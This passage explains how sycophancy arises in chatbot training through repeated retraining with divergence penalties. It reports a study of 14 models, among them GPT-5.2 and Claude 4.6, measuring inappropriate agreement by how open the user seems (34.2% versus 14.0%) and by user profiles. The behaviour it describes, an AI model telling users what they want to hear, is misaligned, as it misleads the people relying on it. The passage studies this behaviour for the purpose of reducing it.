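The choice of base model also matters when a company retrains repeatedly. If each round penalises only the distance from the previous version, the pressures add up. Four rounds at k = 1 with the same scores have the same effect as one round at k = 4, so the sycophantic share in the first example would reach 45% even though no single round moved the model far. Measuring the distance from the original model would prevent this, but would also limit how much the company could improve the chatbot over time.

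Gao and colleagues found that a divergence penalty works much like stopping training early. It is therefore a sensible precaution against errors in the reward model, but it can't correct a preference that the raters actually have.

### Sycophancy in models from 2026

Developers' own sycophancy figures are hard to compare because they depend on the prompts and the grader. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 14 models, including GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet from Anthropic. Without a user profile, some Claude models had rates of inappropriate agreement close to zero, so a model can avoid almost all of it on a demanding test.

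This measurement was independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the researchers had an interest in the result because they worked at Meta and the comparison included two of its Llama models. The measurement also can't confirm figures that the companies obtained with their own tests. It doesn't show how a developer achieved a low rate, since the test examined finished models and not the feedback used to train them.

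The results also depended heavily on how open the user seemed to disagreement. Across the 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to it, 16.6% when the user gave mixed or neutral signals, and 14.0% when the user seemed open. A company that tests a remedy mainly on users who welcome correction would therefore underestimate how much sycophancy remains.

Part of the remaining problem comes from user profiles, not training. The effect of a profile fell by almost half, to 3.87 percentage points, when a long conversation about mathematics and science came between the profile and the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants could summarise profiles differently, or leave them out when a message calls for factual correction. Developers could make either change without retraining the model, but the team did not test whether it would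 make the assistant less useful in other ways.
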